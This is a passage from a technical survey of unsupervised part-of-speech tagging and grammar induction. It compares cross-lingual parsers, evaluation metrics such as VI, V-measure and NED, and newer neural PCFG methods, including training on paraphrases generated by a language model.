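| DMV | 33.2 | 25.3 |
| Tag-only parser from English | 57.0 | 55.0 |
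| The same, adapted with translations | 60.4 | 57.6 |
| Tag-only parser from eight other languages | 61.1 | 56.1 |
| The same, adapted with translations | 63.8 | 59.3 |
| Tag-only parser trained on the language's own treebank | 80.3 | – |

A parser trained on English, without seeing a word of the target language, scored more than 20 points higher than the DMV, even though McDonald and colleagues reversed all the DMV's links whenever that raised its score. Replacing gold tags with projected ones lowered the English parser's score by only two points and the DMV's by eight. On short sentences, Naseem's rules averaged 57.4 percent with gold tags and 49.9 with projected tags, compared with 71.7 and 63.9 for the tag-only parser trained on eight languages. McDonald and colleagues did not find this gap surprising, because their parsers learned from far more information. The comparison measures the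 value of other languages' treebanks, not how good likelihood is as an objective.

Accuracy depends heavily on the parser's source language. A tag-only parser trained on Italian got 74.7 percent of Portuguese links right, while one trained on Danish got 33.3 percent of Greek links right. Differences in annotation may matter as much as differences in grammar. German is closely related to Dutch but was among the worst sources for parsing it, which McDonald and colleagues attribute to the treebanks. Their English parser scored 69.3 percent on short Spanish sentences when trained on the version of the English treebank that Ganchev had used, and 58.0 percent when trained on another version.

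Outside the Indo-European family, the advantage was smaller and less reliable:

| Language | DMV | Tag-only parser from English | Tag-only parser from several Indo-European languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 28.7 | 32.1 | 39.9 |
| Chinese | 41.8 | 53.8 | 41.7 |
| Japanese | 34.6 | 32.2 | 43.3 |

### Two languages without labels

Translations can also help when neither language has any annotation, because words that are ambiguous in one language often have unambiguous translations. *Run*, like many English words, can be a noun or a verb, but French has *course* for the noun and *courir* for the verb. French *porte* can mean "door" or "carries", which are different words in English. Each language's ambiguities come from accidents in its own vocabulary and endings, so they seldom coincide.

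In the earlier corpus of *dog*, *eat* and *run*, every split of the ten *run* tokens between noun and verb had the same likelihood. Translations can break this tie without any tagged sentences. Suppose three of the tokens are aligned with *course*, which a French dictionary lists only as a noun, and seven with *courir*, which it lists only as a verb. The model draws the tags of two aligned words together, and starts with a 90 percent chance that they are the same. In the first E-step, a *run* aligned with *course* is a noun with probability 0.9, and a *run* aligned with *courir* is a noun with probability 0.1, so the expected number of nouns is 3 × 0.9 + 7 × 0.1 = 3.4. It falls to 3.1 after the next step, and EM eventually settles at three.

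*Unsupervised Multilingual Learning for POS Tagging* (Snyder, Naseem and colleagues, 2008) developed this idea more fully. Its hierarchical Bayesian model predicts the tags of both languages together. The model keeps separate parameters for each language and learns which tags tend to occur together in aligned words, so the two languages do not have to use the same tags for the same things. It needs parallel text only for training, and Snyder and colleagues tested the resulting taggers on text in a single language. *Adding More Languages Improves Unsupervised Multilingual Part-of-Speech Tagging* (Snyder, Naseem and colleagues, 2009) extended the approach to many languages at once and achieved the improvement described in its title.

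To induce parse trees without a treebank in any language, Taylor Berg-Kirkpatrick and Dan Klein trained a DMV for each of several languages and used the languages' family tree to keep the parameters of related ones similar. On Spanish sentences of up to ten words with gold tags, their method scored 58.4 percent, while the tag-only parser that McDonald and colleagues trained on other languages' treebanks scored 75.1. For Portuguese the scores were 63.0 and 81.1, and for Danish 41.6 and 58.4.

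## How far do the scores depend on the metric and the annotation scheme?

McDonald and colleagues' English parser lost 11 points of accuracy on short Spanish sentences when they trained it on a different version of the English treebank. If annotation conventions matter that much, some of the low accuracy of likelihood-trained taggers and parsers may come from how researchers scored them rather than from what the models learned.

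### Scoring the same tags four ways

Christodoulopoulos, Goldwater and Steedman (2010), in *Two Decades of Unsupervised POS induction*, ran the word-clustering method of Brown and colleagues with 1 to 200 classes and scored every result against the treebank's 45 tags. Many-to-one accuracy kept rising, to almost 85 percent at 200 classes. It would reach 100 percent if every word of the text had its own class. Learning the mapping from classes to tags on one half of the corpus and scoring it on the other, as Gao and Johnson did, prevents that perfect score but made almost no difference up to 200 classes. One-to-one accuracy peaked at 25 to 30 classes and then fell.

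One-to-one accuracy penalizes a tagger for splitting a tag, even when the split makes sense. A tagger that separates singular from plural nouns agrees with the Penn tags, but with a coarser tag set that has a single noun tag, only one of the two groups can be matched to that tag and the other counts as wrong.

Two other scores avoid matching states to tags. They use the entropy H of the states C and of the gold tags T. Variation of information (VI) adds up what each labeling leaves unknown about the other:

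VI = H(T | C) + H(C | T)

It is measured in bits, and lower is better. V-measure is the harmonic mean of two shares:

h = 1 − H(T | C) / H(T)

c = 1 − H(C | T) / H(C)

V = 2hc / (h + c)

Homogeneity is 1 when each state contains words with only one gold tag. Completeness is 1 when all words with the same gold tag are in one state.

Suppose a text has two singular nouns, two plural nouns and four verbs, and the gold standard has one tag for nouns and one for verbs.

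| Grouping | Many-to-one | One-to-one | VI (bits) | V-measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singular nouns, plural nouns, verbs | 100 | 75 | 0.50 | 80 |
| Three nouns with one verb, three verbs with one noun | 75 | 75 | 1.62 | 19 |
| All words together | 50 | 50 | 1.00 | 0 |
| Every word alone | 100 | 25 | 2.00 | 50 |

One-to-one accuracy gives the sensible split and the muddled grouping the same score. VI distinguishes them, but it scores a single state containing all the words better than the muddled grouping, even though that state carries no information about the tags.

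VI also favors a trivial tagging on the treebank. Christodoulopoulos and colleagues report a VI of 4.33 bits when every word is given the same state. The two uncertainties that Johnson measured for his 50-state EM tagger add up to a VI of 4.46 bits, which is slightly worse. Yet EM's many-to-one accuracy is 62 percent, compared with 14 percent for the single state. Christodoulopoulos and colleagues recommended V-measure for general use because it changed least with the number of states.

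The tag set also affects accuracy, even for taggers trained on tagged text. Elworthy (1995), in *Tagset Design and Inflected Languages*, merged tags in three corpora and retrained an HMM tagger each time. Dropping gender from the French tags raised accuracy on ambiguous words from about 94 to 96 percent, but merging 153 English tags into 95 lowered it from 89.6 to 85.4 percent. He found no consistent relationship between tag set size and accuracy, and advised choosing tags on linguistic grounds.

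### Seven taggers on one corpus

Christodoulopoulos and colleagues then ran seven published systems with default settings on the *Wall Street Journal* text. They used 45 states for the six systems that let the user choose the number.

| System | Many-to-one | One-to-one | V-measure | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brown and colleagues' clustering (1992) | 67.8 | 50.1 | 63.0 | 10 minutes |
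| Clark's clustering with spelling (2003) | 71.2 | 53.8 | 65.5 | 40 minutes |
| Bayesian HMM, Gibbs sampling | 63.2 | 41.5 | 56.2 | 4 hours |
| Bayesian HMM, variational Bayes | 50.2 | 46.5 | 49.2 | 10 hours |
| HMM with posterior regularization | 62.4 | 43.2 | 54.8 | 10 hours on 16 cores |
| HMM with spelling features (2010) | 73.9 | 53.3 | 67.7 | 40 hours on 16 cores |

The seventh system chose 568 classes by itself, which makes its accuracies hard to compare, and its V-measure was middling.

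The metric affects the order of the weaker systems. Variational Bayes is last on many-to-one accuracy and V-measure but ahead of two others on one-to-one accuracy. The same three systems rank highest on all three metrics. Each of them raises the probability of the text under a model that is restricted or has more information. Two allow each word only one class, and two use spelling. The three HMMs with sparse priors or penalties, but without spelling, score lower than a method from 1992.

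Clark's method was the best overall on translations of Orwell's *1984* in eight languages, and every system did best on English. Researchers had developed most of these systems on English newspaper text, so their published scores are probably too optimistic for other languages.

Christodoulopoulos and colleagues also tried a score that needs no gold tags. It measures whether a tagger groups together words that occur in the same frame, such as *blue* and *red* between *the* and *ball*. A supervised tagger, which reproduced the gold tags almost perfectly, scored lower than Brown's clusters. They explain that the gold tags mark only syntactic classes, while meaning also affects which words can replace each other. For example, Brown's clusters have separate classes for weekdays and months, which the gold tags do not.

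### Do better tags give better trees?

One can score tags that serve mainly as input to a parser by the trees they lead to. Headden, McClosky and Charniak (2008), in *Evaluating Unsupervised Part-of-Speech Tagging for Grammar Induction*, ran seven taggers ten times per setting and trained Klein and Manning's models on the resulting tags. The table shows some of their averages for sentences of at most ten words.

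| Source of tags | One-to-one | Many-to-one | VI (bits) | Constituent-context model, F1 | DMV, attachment accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annotators | 100 | 100 | 0 | 71.5 | 45.4 |
| HMM trained by EM, 10 states | 39 | 41 | 4.39 | 58.9 | 36.8 |
| HMM trained by EM, 50 states | 36 | 58 | 4.92 | 56.6 | 39.3 |
| Clark's clustering with spelling, 50 states | 47 | 72 | 3.60 | 31.1 | 31.5 |
| Clustering by neighboring words, 200 states | 32 | 59 | 5.59 | 61.9 | 22.7 |

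Among the four rows with automatic tags, Clark's method scores best on every tagging metric, but the constituent-context model's F1 with Clark's tags was about half its F1 with EM's tags. The DMV's accuracy with automatic tags was highest when it used EM's 50 states. The 200 classes in the last row led to the best phrases and the worst dependency links.

Headden and colleagues measured the relationship across all runs with Kendall's τ, which is the number of pairs of runs that two scores rank in the same order, minus the number they rank in opposite order, divided by the total number of pairs. Across four tagging metrics and three grammar models, τ was between −0.25 and 0.29. Even at 0.29, the two scores rank only about 65 percent of pairs in the same order, compared with 50 percent for unrelated scores.

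Tagging accuracy tracked the performance of a supervised parser better than VI did. When Headden and colleagues replaced the gold tags in the training trees with automatic ones, the correlation (τ) with the parser's F1 was 0.83 for many-to-one accuracy, 0.62 for one-to-one accuracy and 0.25 for VI. They tested only two taggers, and only on English.

The constituent-context model and the DMV produced better trees from gold tags than from any automatic tags. But in a model that combines both models, several sets of automatic tags led to a higher F1 than the gold tags, up to 64.2 percent against 56.5. Spitkovsky, Alshawi and colleagues (2011), in *Unsupervised Dependency Parsing without Gold Part-of-Speech Tags*, also found automatic word clusters that led to better dependency grammars than the gold tags did. A tagger's agreement with annotators is therefore a poor guide to whether its categories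 are useful for learning grammar without trees.

### Which word is the head?

Dependency trees require a head for every phrase, and linguists disagree about some of the choices. In *the dog*, one could treat the noun as the head because it carries most of the meaning and because plural nouns can appear without an article, as in "dogs bark". But a singular noun like *dog* usually can't be a subject without a determiner, which is a reason to treat the determiner as the head.

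*Neutralizing Linguistically Problematic Annotations in Unsupervised Dependency Parsing Evaluation* (Schwartz, Abend and colleagues, 2011) lists five structures whose annotation is contested and gives the share of words in the *Wall Street Journal* training text that take part in each.

| Structure | Share of words (percent) | Competing analyses |
|---|---|---|
| Prepositional phrase, "in the house" | 32.7 | Preposition or noun as head; article above or below the noun |
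| Proper names, "John Doe" | 18.5 | Last name as head, or a more complex rule |
| Infinitive, "to eat" | 4.5 | *to* or the verb as head |
| Coordination, "John and Mary" | 2.9 | *John* heads both other words, or *John* heads *and*, which heads *Mary* |
| Modal verb, "can eat" | 2.4 | Modal or main verb as head |

Together, these structures involve 42.9 percent of the words. Researchers also scored English parsers against three sets of dependency trees, all converted from the same Penn Treebank phrases. Two of the conversions assign different heads to 14.4 percent of the words in the usual test section.

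To test how much these choices matter, Schwartz and colleagues changed the probabilities that control the direction of contested links in three trained parsers. To make nouns the heads of their articles, for example, they made nouns very likely to take an article on the left and articles very unlikely to take a noun on the right. They chose which parameters to change by looking at each parser's most frequent errors, and changed at most 18 of several thousand per parser. The next table gives scores before and after the changes on test sentences of every length.

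| Parser | Attachment accuracy | Undirected accuracy | Neutral edge direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original DMV | 34.6 → 43.9 | 52.9 → 54.2 | 66.6 → 63.0 |
| DMV with a prior that relates similar tags (Cohen and Smith, 2009) | 39.9 → 54.6 | 49.2 → 56.9 | 62.6 → 66.8 |
| DMV trained as in *From Baby Steps to Leapfrog* | 41.6 → 54.3 | 55.9 → 59.4 | 67.8 → 66.8 |

Attachment accuracy rose by 9 to 15 points, as much as many published improvements. Undirected accuracy rose less, but using it doesn't remove the problem, because reversing a link between two words also changes how the pair attaches to the rest of the sentence.

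The last column shows neutral edge direction (NED), the measure that Schwartz and colleagues proposed instead. It counts a word as correct if its predicted head is its gold head, one of its gold dependents, or the head of its gold head. In their gold trees for "in the house", *in* heads *house* and *house* heads *the*. The parsers they studied tended to produce two other analyses.

| Predicted analysis | Attachment accuracy | Undirected accuracy | NED |
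|---|---|---|---|
| *in* heads *the*, *the* heads *house* | 1 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| *house* heads *in*, *in* heads *the* | 0 of 3 | 1 of 3 | 3 of 3 |

Scoring one conversion of the treebank against another gave an attachment accuracy of 85.6 percent, an undirected accuracy of 90.3 and an NED of 95.3. The ranking of systems also depends on the metric. Berg-Kirkpatrick and colleagues' DMV with added features scored 15 points higher than the original on attachment accuracy (49.6 against 34.6) but about five points lower on NED (61.8 against 66.6).

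NED also counts some real errors as correct. In "big house", *house* is the undisputed head of *big*, but NED also accepts *big* as the head of *house*. If a parser makes each word of "Factory payrolls fell in September" depend on the word before it, NED counts four of the five heads as correct, the same as undirected accuracy. Schwartz and colleagues therefore recommend reporting NED together with attachment accuracy.

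### Chance, punctuation and averages

Short sentences are easy to parse partly by luck. A tree over n words has n − 1 links, out of n(n − 1)/2 possible pairs of words. If a parser picks a tree at random from all possible ones, each pair is equally likely to be linked, with probability

(n − 1) / (n(n − 1)/2) = 2/n

A random tree gets on average 40 percent of the undirected links right in a five-word sentence, 20 percent in a ten-word sentence and 10 percent in a twenty-word sentence. The chance of getting the whole tree right is 1/n^(n−2) for a sentence of n words, or 1 in 125 for five words.

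In *On the feasibility of dependency parsing of non-human sequences*, Ferrer-i-Cancho, Hobaiter and colleagues (2026) calculated the share of links that random trees would get right on average. They wanted to know whether one could judge a parser for the calls and gestures of apes, for which there are no gold trees. The share was 79 percent for chimpanzee call sequences of two or more calls, because these sequences are so short. Across 21 human languages, it averaged 28 percent for sentences of up to ten words and 13 percent for all sentences. Most early results on the DMV used only the short sentences, so they should be compared with the 28 percent baseline.

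Phrase-structure scores depend on seemingly minor choices. Li, Cao and colleagues (2020), in *An Empirical Comparison of Unsupervised Constituency Parsing Methods*, found that some researchers remove punctuation and others keep it, and that some count the whole sentence as a phrase while others don't. The mechanical tree that always splits off the first word shows the effect. For "Factory payrolls fell in September", its F1 is:

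| | Whole sentence counted | Whole sentence not counted |
|---|---|---|
| Without the final period | 75 | 67 |
| With the final period | 22 | 0 |

When the final period is kept, every phrase in a right-branching tree ends in the period, but the only gold phrase that does is the whole sentence. On test sentences of up to ten words with punctuation, Li and colleagues measured an F1 score of 22.6 percent for this baseline when the whole sentence counted as a phrase, and 1.0 percent when it did not. They also compared averaging F1 over sentences with pooling all the phrases first, which gives long sentences more weight. Scores for the same parses sometimes differed by more than 20 points between scoring methods.

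The training text affects the scores as much as the scoring method does. The following F1 scores are for all English test sentences, with punctuation removed, and were all computed the same way. PRPN, DIORA and URNNG are neural parsers from 2018 and 2019.

| Parser | Trained on sentences of up to 10 words | Trained on up to 40 words |
|---|---|---|
| Constituent-context model, with gold tags | 52.5 | 44.3 |
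| PRPN | 22.9 | 45.4 |
| DIORA, with word vectors trained on other text | 25.1 | 49.4 |
| URNNG | 38.4 | 39.6 |
| Always branching right | 39.6 | 39.6 |

Klein and Manning's 2002 model, trained on short sentences, beat all the neural parsers in the table, but its advantage depended heavily on gold tags. On test sentences of up to ten words, its F1 fell from 70.1 to 57.3 when it used words instead.

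Li and colleagues report that URNNG had learned to produce mostly right-branching trees, which is why its score in the last column matches the right-branching baseline. On Japanese, which mostly branches left, it scored 8.9 percent and the baseline 8.5. Readers could not tell from an English score alone whether a parser had learned anything beyond the direction of branching. Li and colleagues found no clear advantage for the newer models, though they tuned the neural ones for only a limited time and without gold trees.

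### Labeled trees behind unsupervised parsers

Many developers of neural parsers used gold trees for tuning. Shi, Livescu and Gimpel (2020), in *On the Role of Supervision in Unsupervised Constituency Parsing*, point out that the developers of several systems had chosen settings, or when to stop training, by F1 on the 1,700 annotated sentences of the treebank's development section. They asked how good a parser could be if it were trained directly on those sentences.

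They tuned four unsupervised parsers with different numbers of annotated sentences. When they used none, they chose settings by perplexity or a similar measure of fit to unannotated text. For comparison, they trained a supervised parser on the same few annotated sentences, using word vectors from a language model trained on unannotated text.

| Annotated sentences | PRPN | DIORA | Compound PCFG | ON-LSTM | Supervised parser | Supervised parser, with both additions |
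|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42.4 | 46.6 | 39.2 | 39.0 | – | – |
| 15 | 44.6 | 47.7 | 39.2 | 51.5 | 42.1 | 53.4 |
| 55 | 44.7 | 47.6 | 39.2 | 51.1 | 55.5 | 61.2 |
| 1,700 | 44.9 | 48.0 | 39.2 | 52.0 | 81.2 | 85.1 |

The two additions were new sentences, made by swapping phrases between the annotated ones, and further training on the parser's own output for unannotated text. With them, 15 annotated sentences were enough to beat every unsupervised parser in the table, compared with 55 without them.

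These figures are for a vocabulary of 35,000 words. Shi and colleagues found that the compound PCFG, a grammar whose rule probabilities a neural network computes separately for each sentence, did much better when they kept only the 10,000 most frequent words and replaced the rest with one symbol. About 80 percent of the replaced words were nouns or adjectives, so this may have acted as a crude form of tagging.

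ON-LSTM is a neural language model that predicts each word from the words before it, and its trees are derived from its internal calculations. Choosing its settings by how well it predicted text gave an F1 of 39.0, while choosing them with 15 gold trees gave 51.5. Likelihood was again a poor guide to the trees, here when choosing between trained models rather than when training one. Shi and colleagues recommend tuning without any gold trees, or using as few as possible and comparing the result with a supervised parser trained on the same ones.

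### How much of the gap comes from the scoring?

For tags learned without a dictionary, EM scores 40 percent under one metric and 62 percent under another. A supervised tagger gets almost 98 percent under both, so EM trails it by more than 35 points even under the metric that gives EM the higher score. Merialdo's tagger was scored with the same tags, test words and metric at every iteration, so a change of metric can't have caused its accuracy to fall. Some of the fall may come from EM being more consistent than the annotators, as Liang and Klein found for words like *stock-index*.

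For dependency trees, the results of Schwartz and colleagues give a rough estimate of how much the scores depend on the annotation scheme. They fitted the DMV to gold trees and got 69.9 percent attachment accuracy on the same test section. The original unsupervised DMV scored 35.3 points lower, and correcting its contested links recovered 9.3 points, or about a quarter of the gap. For the other two parsers, the corrections recovered a little under half of the gap. These shares are probably too high, because the researchers picked the corrections by comparing the parsers' output with the gold trees.

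Disagreements over which word is the head also can't explain some of the changes that Liang and Klein saw when they started EM from the gold trees. In "the big dog", EM raised the likelihood by making *the* depend on *big* instead of *dog*. None of the competing annotation schemes analyzes the phrase that way, and NED counts it as an error, because in the gold tree *big* is neither the head of *the*, nor its dependent, nor the head of its head. Spitkovsky and colleagues measured losses of up to 19.1 points from the gold start before NED existed, so we don't know how many of those points it would restore.

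The phrase-structure trees in these experiments don't mark heads, so disagreements about which word is the head can't affect the scores. Pereira and Schabes's grammar trained on raw text did far worse than the one trained on bracketed text, even under a measure that didn't penalize extra divisions inside flat phrases. Most of Smith and Eisner's annealed models had higher likelihood but lower F1 than the EM models, on the same test sentences and with the same scoring.

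Hidden supervision makes the gap look smaller than it is, unlike disputed heads and harsh metrics, which make it look larger. When developers choose a parser's settings using gold trees, its F1 is higher than likelihood alone would have given it, by 12.5 points for ON-LSTM.

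## Have neural grammars closed the gap between likelihood and accuracy?

Neural grammars trained by likelihood find English phrases much better than the older PCFGs did. *Holographic Neural PCFG for Unsupervised Parsing* (Yamaki, Mochihashi and colleagues, 2026) lists an F1 of 65.1 percent for the best such grammar on the Penn Treebank's test section, compared with 39.5 percent for trees that always branch right. But a higher likelihood is still a poor sign of better trees, and the most accurate recent parsers also learn from other parsers or from a large language model.

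### Rules that share parameters

In a classical HMM or PCFG, each probability is a separate number, so evidence about one word or rule has no direct effect on similar ones. In 2010, Taylor Berg-Kirkpatrick and colleagues computed the probabilities from features instead. For a tag t and a word w,

P(w | t) = exp(λ · f(w, t)) / Σ_w′ exp(λ · f(w′, t))

where f lists the features, such as "ends in *-ing* and has tag t", and λ holds their weights. Every word that ends in *-ing* changes the same weight, so common words help the model classify rare ones. This is the HMM with spelling features that did so much better than the plain HMM in Stratos's comparison, although both maximize likelihood.

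Kim, Dyer and Rush (2019), in *Compound Probabilistic Context-Free Grammars for Grammar Induction*, applied the same principle to phrase-structure trees. In their neural PCFG, each phrase symbol A has a vector w_A, and each pair of children B C has a vector u_BC:

P(A → B C) = exp(u_BC · w_A) / Σ exp(u_B′C′ · w_A), summing over all pairs B′ C′

Suppose A has the vector (1, 0) and another symbol D has (0.8, 0.6). To make A → B C more probable, training adds a multiple of w_A to u_BC. Adding half of w_A raises the score of A → B C by 0.5 and the score of D → B C by 0.4. In a table of separate probabilities, the probability of D → B C would not change.

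The sharing does not make the model smaller. With 30 phrase symbols and 60 word classes, there are 30 × 90² = 243,000 rules that rewrite a symbol as two. Giving each of the 8,100 pairs of children a vector of only 64 numbers already takes 518,400 parameters. The sharing also barely restricts the grammar, because vectors of 30 numbers are enough to approximate any table with 30 rows arbitrarily closely. The highest possible likelihood is therefore the same as for the classical PCFG, so the improvement must come from which grammar training reaches.

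Kim and colleagues also proposed the compound PCFG, which draws a vector for each sentence that shifts all the rule probabilities in that sentence. Distant parts of a tree can then depend on each other, unlike in an ordinary PCFG. Once the vector is fixed, the inside algorithm still sums over all trees exactly. Summing over the possible vectors is too hard, so training raises a lower bound on the likelihood. On the English test section, the neural PCFG scored 50.8 and the compound PCFG 55.2.

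Later researchers gained more by adding symbols. In 2023, Wei Liu and colleagues made this affordable with the simple neural PCFG, which assumes that a parent chooses its left and right children independently:

P(A → B C) = P(left child B | A) · P(right child C | A)

With 4,096 phrase symbols and 8,192 word classes, the model has over 600 billion possible rules but only about 100 million left and right probabilities. It scored 65.1 at this size and 51.1 with 128 phrase symbols.

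### Equal likelihood, different trees

Park and Kim (2024), in *Structural Optimization Ambiguity and Simplicity Bias in Unsupervised Neural Grammar Induction*, prove that two settings of a grammar's probabilities can make every sentence equally probable and still prefer different trees. Their proof covers grammars with a single word class. Take such a grammar with one phrase symbol N, one word class T, and three rules. N → T T has probability 0.4, and the other two share the remaining 0.6. "Factory payrolls fell" has two binary trees:

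| | P(N → N T) | P(N → T N) | (Factory payrolls) fell | Factory (payrolls fell) | Sum of both trees |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammar 1 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.20 | 0.04 | 0.24 |
| Grammar 2 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.04 | 0.20 | 0.24 |

(The word probabilities multiply every entry by the same amount.) Likelihood depends only on the last column, so it gives no reason to prefer the first grammar, which has the right tree. The same holds for sentences of any length, because only the sum of the two rules' probabilities matters.

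A grammar with one word class treats all words alike, which makes this an extreme case. But Park and Kim point out that every grammar starts training in this position if its probabilities are uniform. For larger grammars, their evidence is indirect. They trained a PCFG with 4,500 phrase symbols from 32 random starts and found almost no correlation between likelihood and F1 on the test section. F1 also varied more from run to run as they added symbols. Like Smith's experiment with the DMV, this shows that runs with similar likelihoods can produce very different trees, but it doesn't show that the grammars' likelihoods are exactly equal.

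They also argue that likelihood favors trees that reuse a few rules. If four different rules rewrite the same symbol within one tree, the product of their probabilities is at most (1/4)⁴ = 1/256, whereas the product for a single rule used four times can be 1. Trained grammars with 5, 15 and 30 phrase symbols did use fewer distinct rules per sentence than the gold trees. Liang and Klein had described a similar drift toward regularity in classical models.

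Park and Kim's remedy, parse-focusing, changes which trees count in the likelihood. Several unsupervised parsers, already trained on the same text, each produce a tree for every sentence. Training then weights each stretch of words by e raised to the number of these trees that contain it as a phrase. With three parsers, a phrase found in all three trees gets about 20 times the weight of a stretch that is a phrase in none of them.

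### Symbols that collapse into one another

Sharing parameters also has a drawback. Park and Kim (2025), in *Probability Distribution Collapse*, found that many symbols of a neural PCFG end up with nearly the same rules, which wastes much of the grammar. They compared symbols by the Jensen–Shannon divergence between their rule probabilities, which is 0 for identical distributions and about 0.69 for distributions with nothing in common. A pair of symbols with a divergence of 0.2 shared 71 percent of the rules that made up most of their probability.

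One cause is the length of the vectors for pairs of children. The score u_BC · w_A is the product of the two vectors' lengths and the cosine of the angle between them. If training on rules for one parent doubles the length of u_BC, the score of B C doubles under every other parent too, so the parents' distributions become more alike. Very large gradients and network units that get stuck at zero also contribute. Park and Kim fixed the length of the child vectors and changed the network to avoid the other two problems.

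The table shows the effect on English F1 for grammars with 30 phrase symbols. The second column of scores uses trees from three other unsupervised parsers, and the third uses gold trees.

| Grammar | Likelihood over all trees | Focused on other parsers' trees | Focused on gold trees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary neural PCFG | 52.3 | 68.3 | 72.6 |
| Neural PCFG with the repair | 46.2 | 69.4 | 73.7 |

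The repair gave a slightly better parser when good trees guided training, and a worse one when training used only likelihood. The scores of the likelihood-trained models varied by several points between runs, so the drop from 52.3 to 46.2 is uncertain. But the repaired grammar could clearly represent much better trees than it learned from likelihood alone, since its F1 reached 70.2 with 90 phrase symbols and training guided by other parsers' trees.

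### Eight runs of the same model

Chen, He and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Unsupervised Constituency Parsing via Maximizing Semantic Information*, measured how closely likelihood tracks accuracy. They trained eight copies of each of five neural PCFGs by likelihood for 30,000 steps, changing only the random start. For each sentence in the English development section, they ranked the eight copies by the likelihood they gave it and by the F1 of their trees, then computed the Spearman correlation between the two rankings, which is 1 when the rankings are identical and near 0 when they are unrelated.

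Averaged over sentences, the correlation between probability and parsing accuracy was between −0.01 and 0.02 for four of the models and 0.11 for the fifth, so the copy that gave a sentence the highest probability was hardly more likely than the others to parse it well.

Chen and colleagues also compared whole models, correlating the average likelihood of versions saved during training with their overall F1. For the neural PCFG, the correlation was strong early on but fell below 0.4 late in training. Early versions include some very poor grammars, which likelihood can separate from reasonable ones. By the end, the eight copies had nearly the same likelihood but different F1 scores. Some of the early correlation may reflect only that both quantities rise with training, since the study pooled versions from different steps. Even so, the pattern explains how training on likelihood can produce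 a fairly good parser even though likelihood is useless for choosing among the finished ones.

### Phrases that survive paraphrase

Chen and colleagues proposed a different quantity to maximize, based on the idea that a phrase carries a unit of meaning and tends to stay in one piece when someone rewords the sentence. They had GPT-4o mini, a language model made by OpenAI, rewrite each sentence in several ways. For each rewriting, they found the maximal shared stretches, meaning the runs of words that occur in both versions and are not part of a longer shared run. Here are four possible rewritings of "Factory payrolls fell in September":

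| Rewriting | Maximal shared stretches |
|---|---|
| In September, factory payrolls fell. | *factory payrolls fell*; *in September* |
| It was factory payrolls that fell in September. | *factory payrolls*; *fell in September* |
| Did factory payrolls fall in September? | *factory payrolls*; *in September* |
| What happened to factory payrolls? They fell in September. | *factory payrolls*; *fell in September* |

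*In September* also occurs in the second and fourth rewritings, but only within a longer shared stretch, so it isn't counted there. The counts are 3 for *factory payrolls*, 2 each for *fell in September* and *in September*, and 1 for *factory payrolls fell*. The counts of a tree's phrases add up to 7 for the correct tree, 6 for the tree that groups *fell* with the subject, and 4 for the tree that always branches right. Without the fourth rewriting, the first two trees would tie at 5, so the result depends on which paraphrases the language model writes.

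The full score also takes into account how common a stretch is. For a tree t of a sentence x,

score(t) = Σ over phrases s in t of F(s) · log( number of sentences in the corpus / number that share s with x as a maximal stretch )

where F(s) is the count from the paraphrases, which Chen and colleagues put on a logarithmic scale. The logarithm is small for a stretch like *of the*, which many sentences share. Pairs like this had misled earlier grammars.

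To train a grammar with this score, Chen and colleagues repeat these steps:

1. Run the inside algorithm and compute, for each stretch of words, the probability that it is a phrase.
2. Define a distribution over trees in which a tree's probability is proportional to the product of its phrases' probabilities, and draw some trees from it.
3. Raise the probability of trees that score above the average of the sample, and lower the probability of the others.

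The objective still includes the likelihood, because it made training much more stable, and adds a term that prevents the distribution over trees from narrowing too soon. The table shows English F1 for five grammars, averaged over three runs.

| Grammar | Likelihood only | With the paraphrase score |
|---|---|---|
| Neural PCFG | 51.0 | 64.5 |
| Compound PCFG | 53.8 | 65.7 |
| TN-PCFG, a compressed grammar with 1,024 phrase symbols | 53.4 | 66.6 |
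| Simple neural PCFG | 58.2 | 67.2 |
| Simple compound PCFG | 49.4 | 67.3 |

Among grammars of the same size, training with the paraphrase score instead of likelihood raised accuracy by an average of 13.1 points in English, 7.3 in French, 6.0 in Chinese and 4.9 in German. On the English test section, the best grammar trained with the paraphrase score was only 1.8 points ahead of the larger likelihood-trained grammar of Liu and colleagues. Much of the improvement came from verb phrases. The neural PCFG found 28 percent of them when trained by likelihood and 66 percent when trained with the paraphrase score.

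The paraphrase score correlated with sentence-level accuracy even in the eight copies trained by likelihood alone, with coefficients between 0.63 and 0.93. But choosing the highest-scoring tree for each sentence, without any grammar, gave an F1 of only 58.3. The grammars scored 6 to 9 points higher because they generalize across sentences, which averages out some of the noise in the paraphrases.

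This training uses no gold trees, but the language model brings in a great deal of outside knowledge. It is prompted to write passives, questions with answers, and sentences of the form "it was … that …", which are among the constructions linguists use to test whether words form a phrase. De Marcken had used the same kind of evidence to defend *on ice* as a phrase. When Chen and colleagues asked GPT-4o mini for brackets directly, its F1 was 36.2, below the right-branching baseline, so it did not simply pass on treebank-style trees. Its knowledge of syntax shows in how it moves words around when it paraphrases. A neural PCFG trained on worse paraphrases from a much smaller language model, with half a billion parameters, still scored 59.0, eight points above one trained on likelihood alone.

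### Scores in July 2026

Yamaki and colleagues' holographic PCFG keeps the independent choice of left and right children but replaces the network that scores rules with a fixed formula. It combines the vectors of a parent a and a child b by circular correlation,

(a ⋆ b)ₖ = Σᵢ aᵢ · b₍ₖ₊ᵢ₎, with positions wrapping around at the end of the vector

and takes the dot product of the result with a learned vector r. There is one r for left children, one for right children and one for words. The order matters, so the score of A as the parent of B differs from that of B as the parent of A. If a = (1, 0, 0) and b = (0, 1, 0), then a ⋆ b is (0, 1, 0) but b ⋆ a is (0, 0, 1). When Yamaki and colleagues substituted operations that ignore order, F1 fell by 12 to 14 points under likelihood training. The formula uses 99.94 percent fewer parameters for scoring rules than the simple neural PCFG.

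| Method | English test F1 |
|---|---|
| Always branching right | 39.5 |
| Neural PCFG, likelihood | 50.8 |
| Holographic PCFG, likelihood | 64.6 |
| Simple neural PCFG, likelihood | 65.1 |
| Simple compound PCFG, paraphrase score | 66.9 |
| Holographic PCFG, paraphrase score | 68.1 |
| Best possible binary trees | 84.3 |

When trained to maximize likelihood, the holographic PCFG did not beat the 2023 model, though its scores varied less between runs (a standard deviation of 0.4 points, compared with 2.1). This comparison excludes the 70.2 that Park and Kim obtained by training on other parsers' trees. A PCFG may be unable to reach even the highest score possible for binary trees, since the simple neural PCFG scored 74.8 when Chen and colleagues trained it on gold trees.

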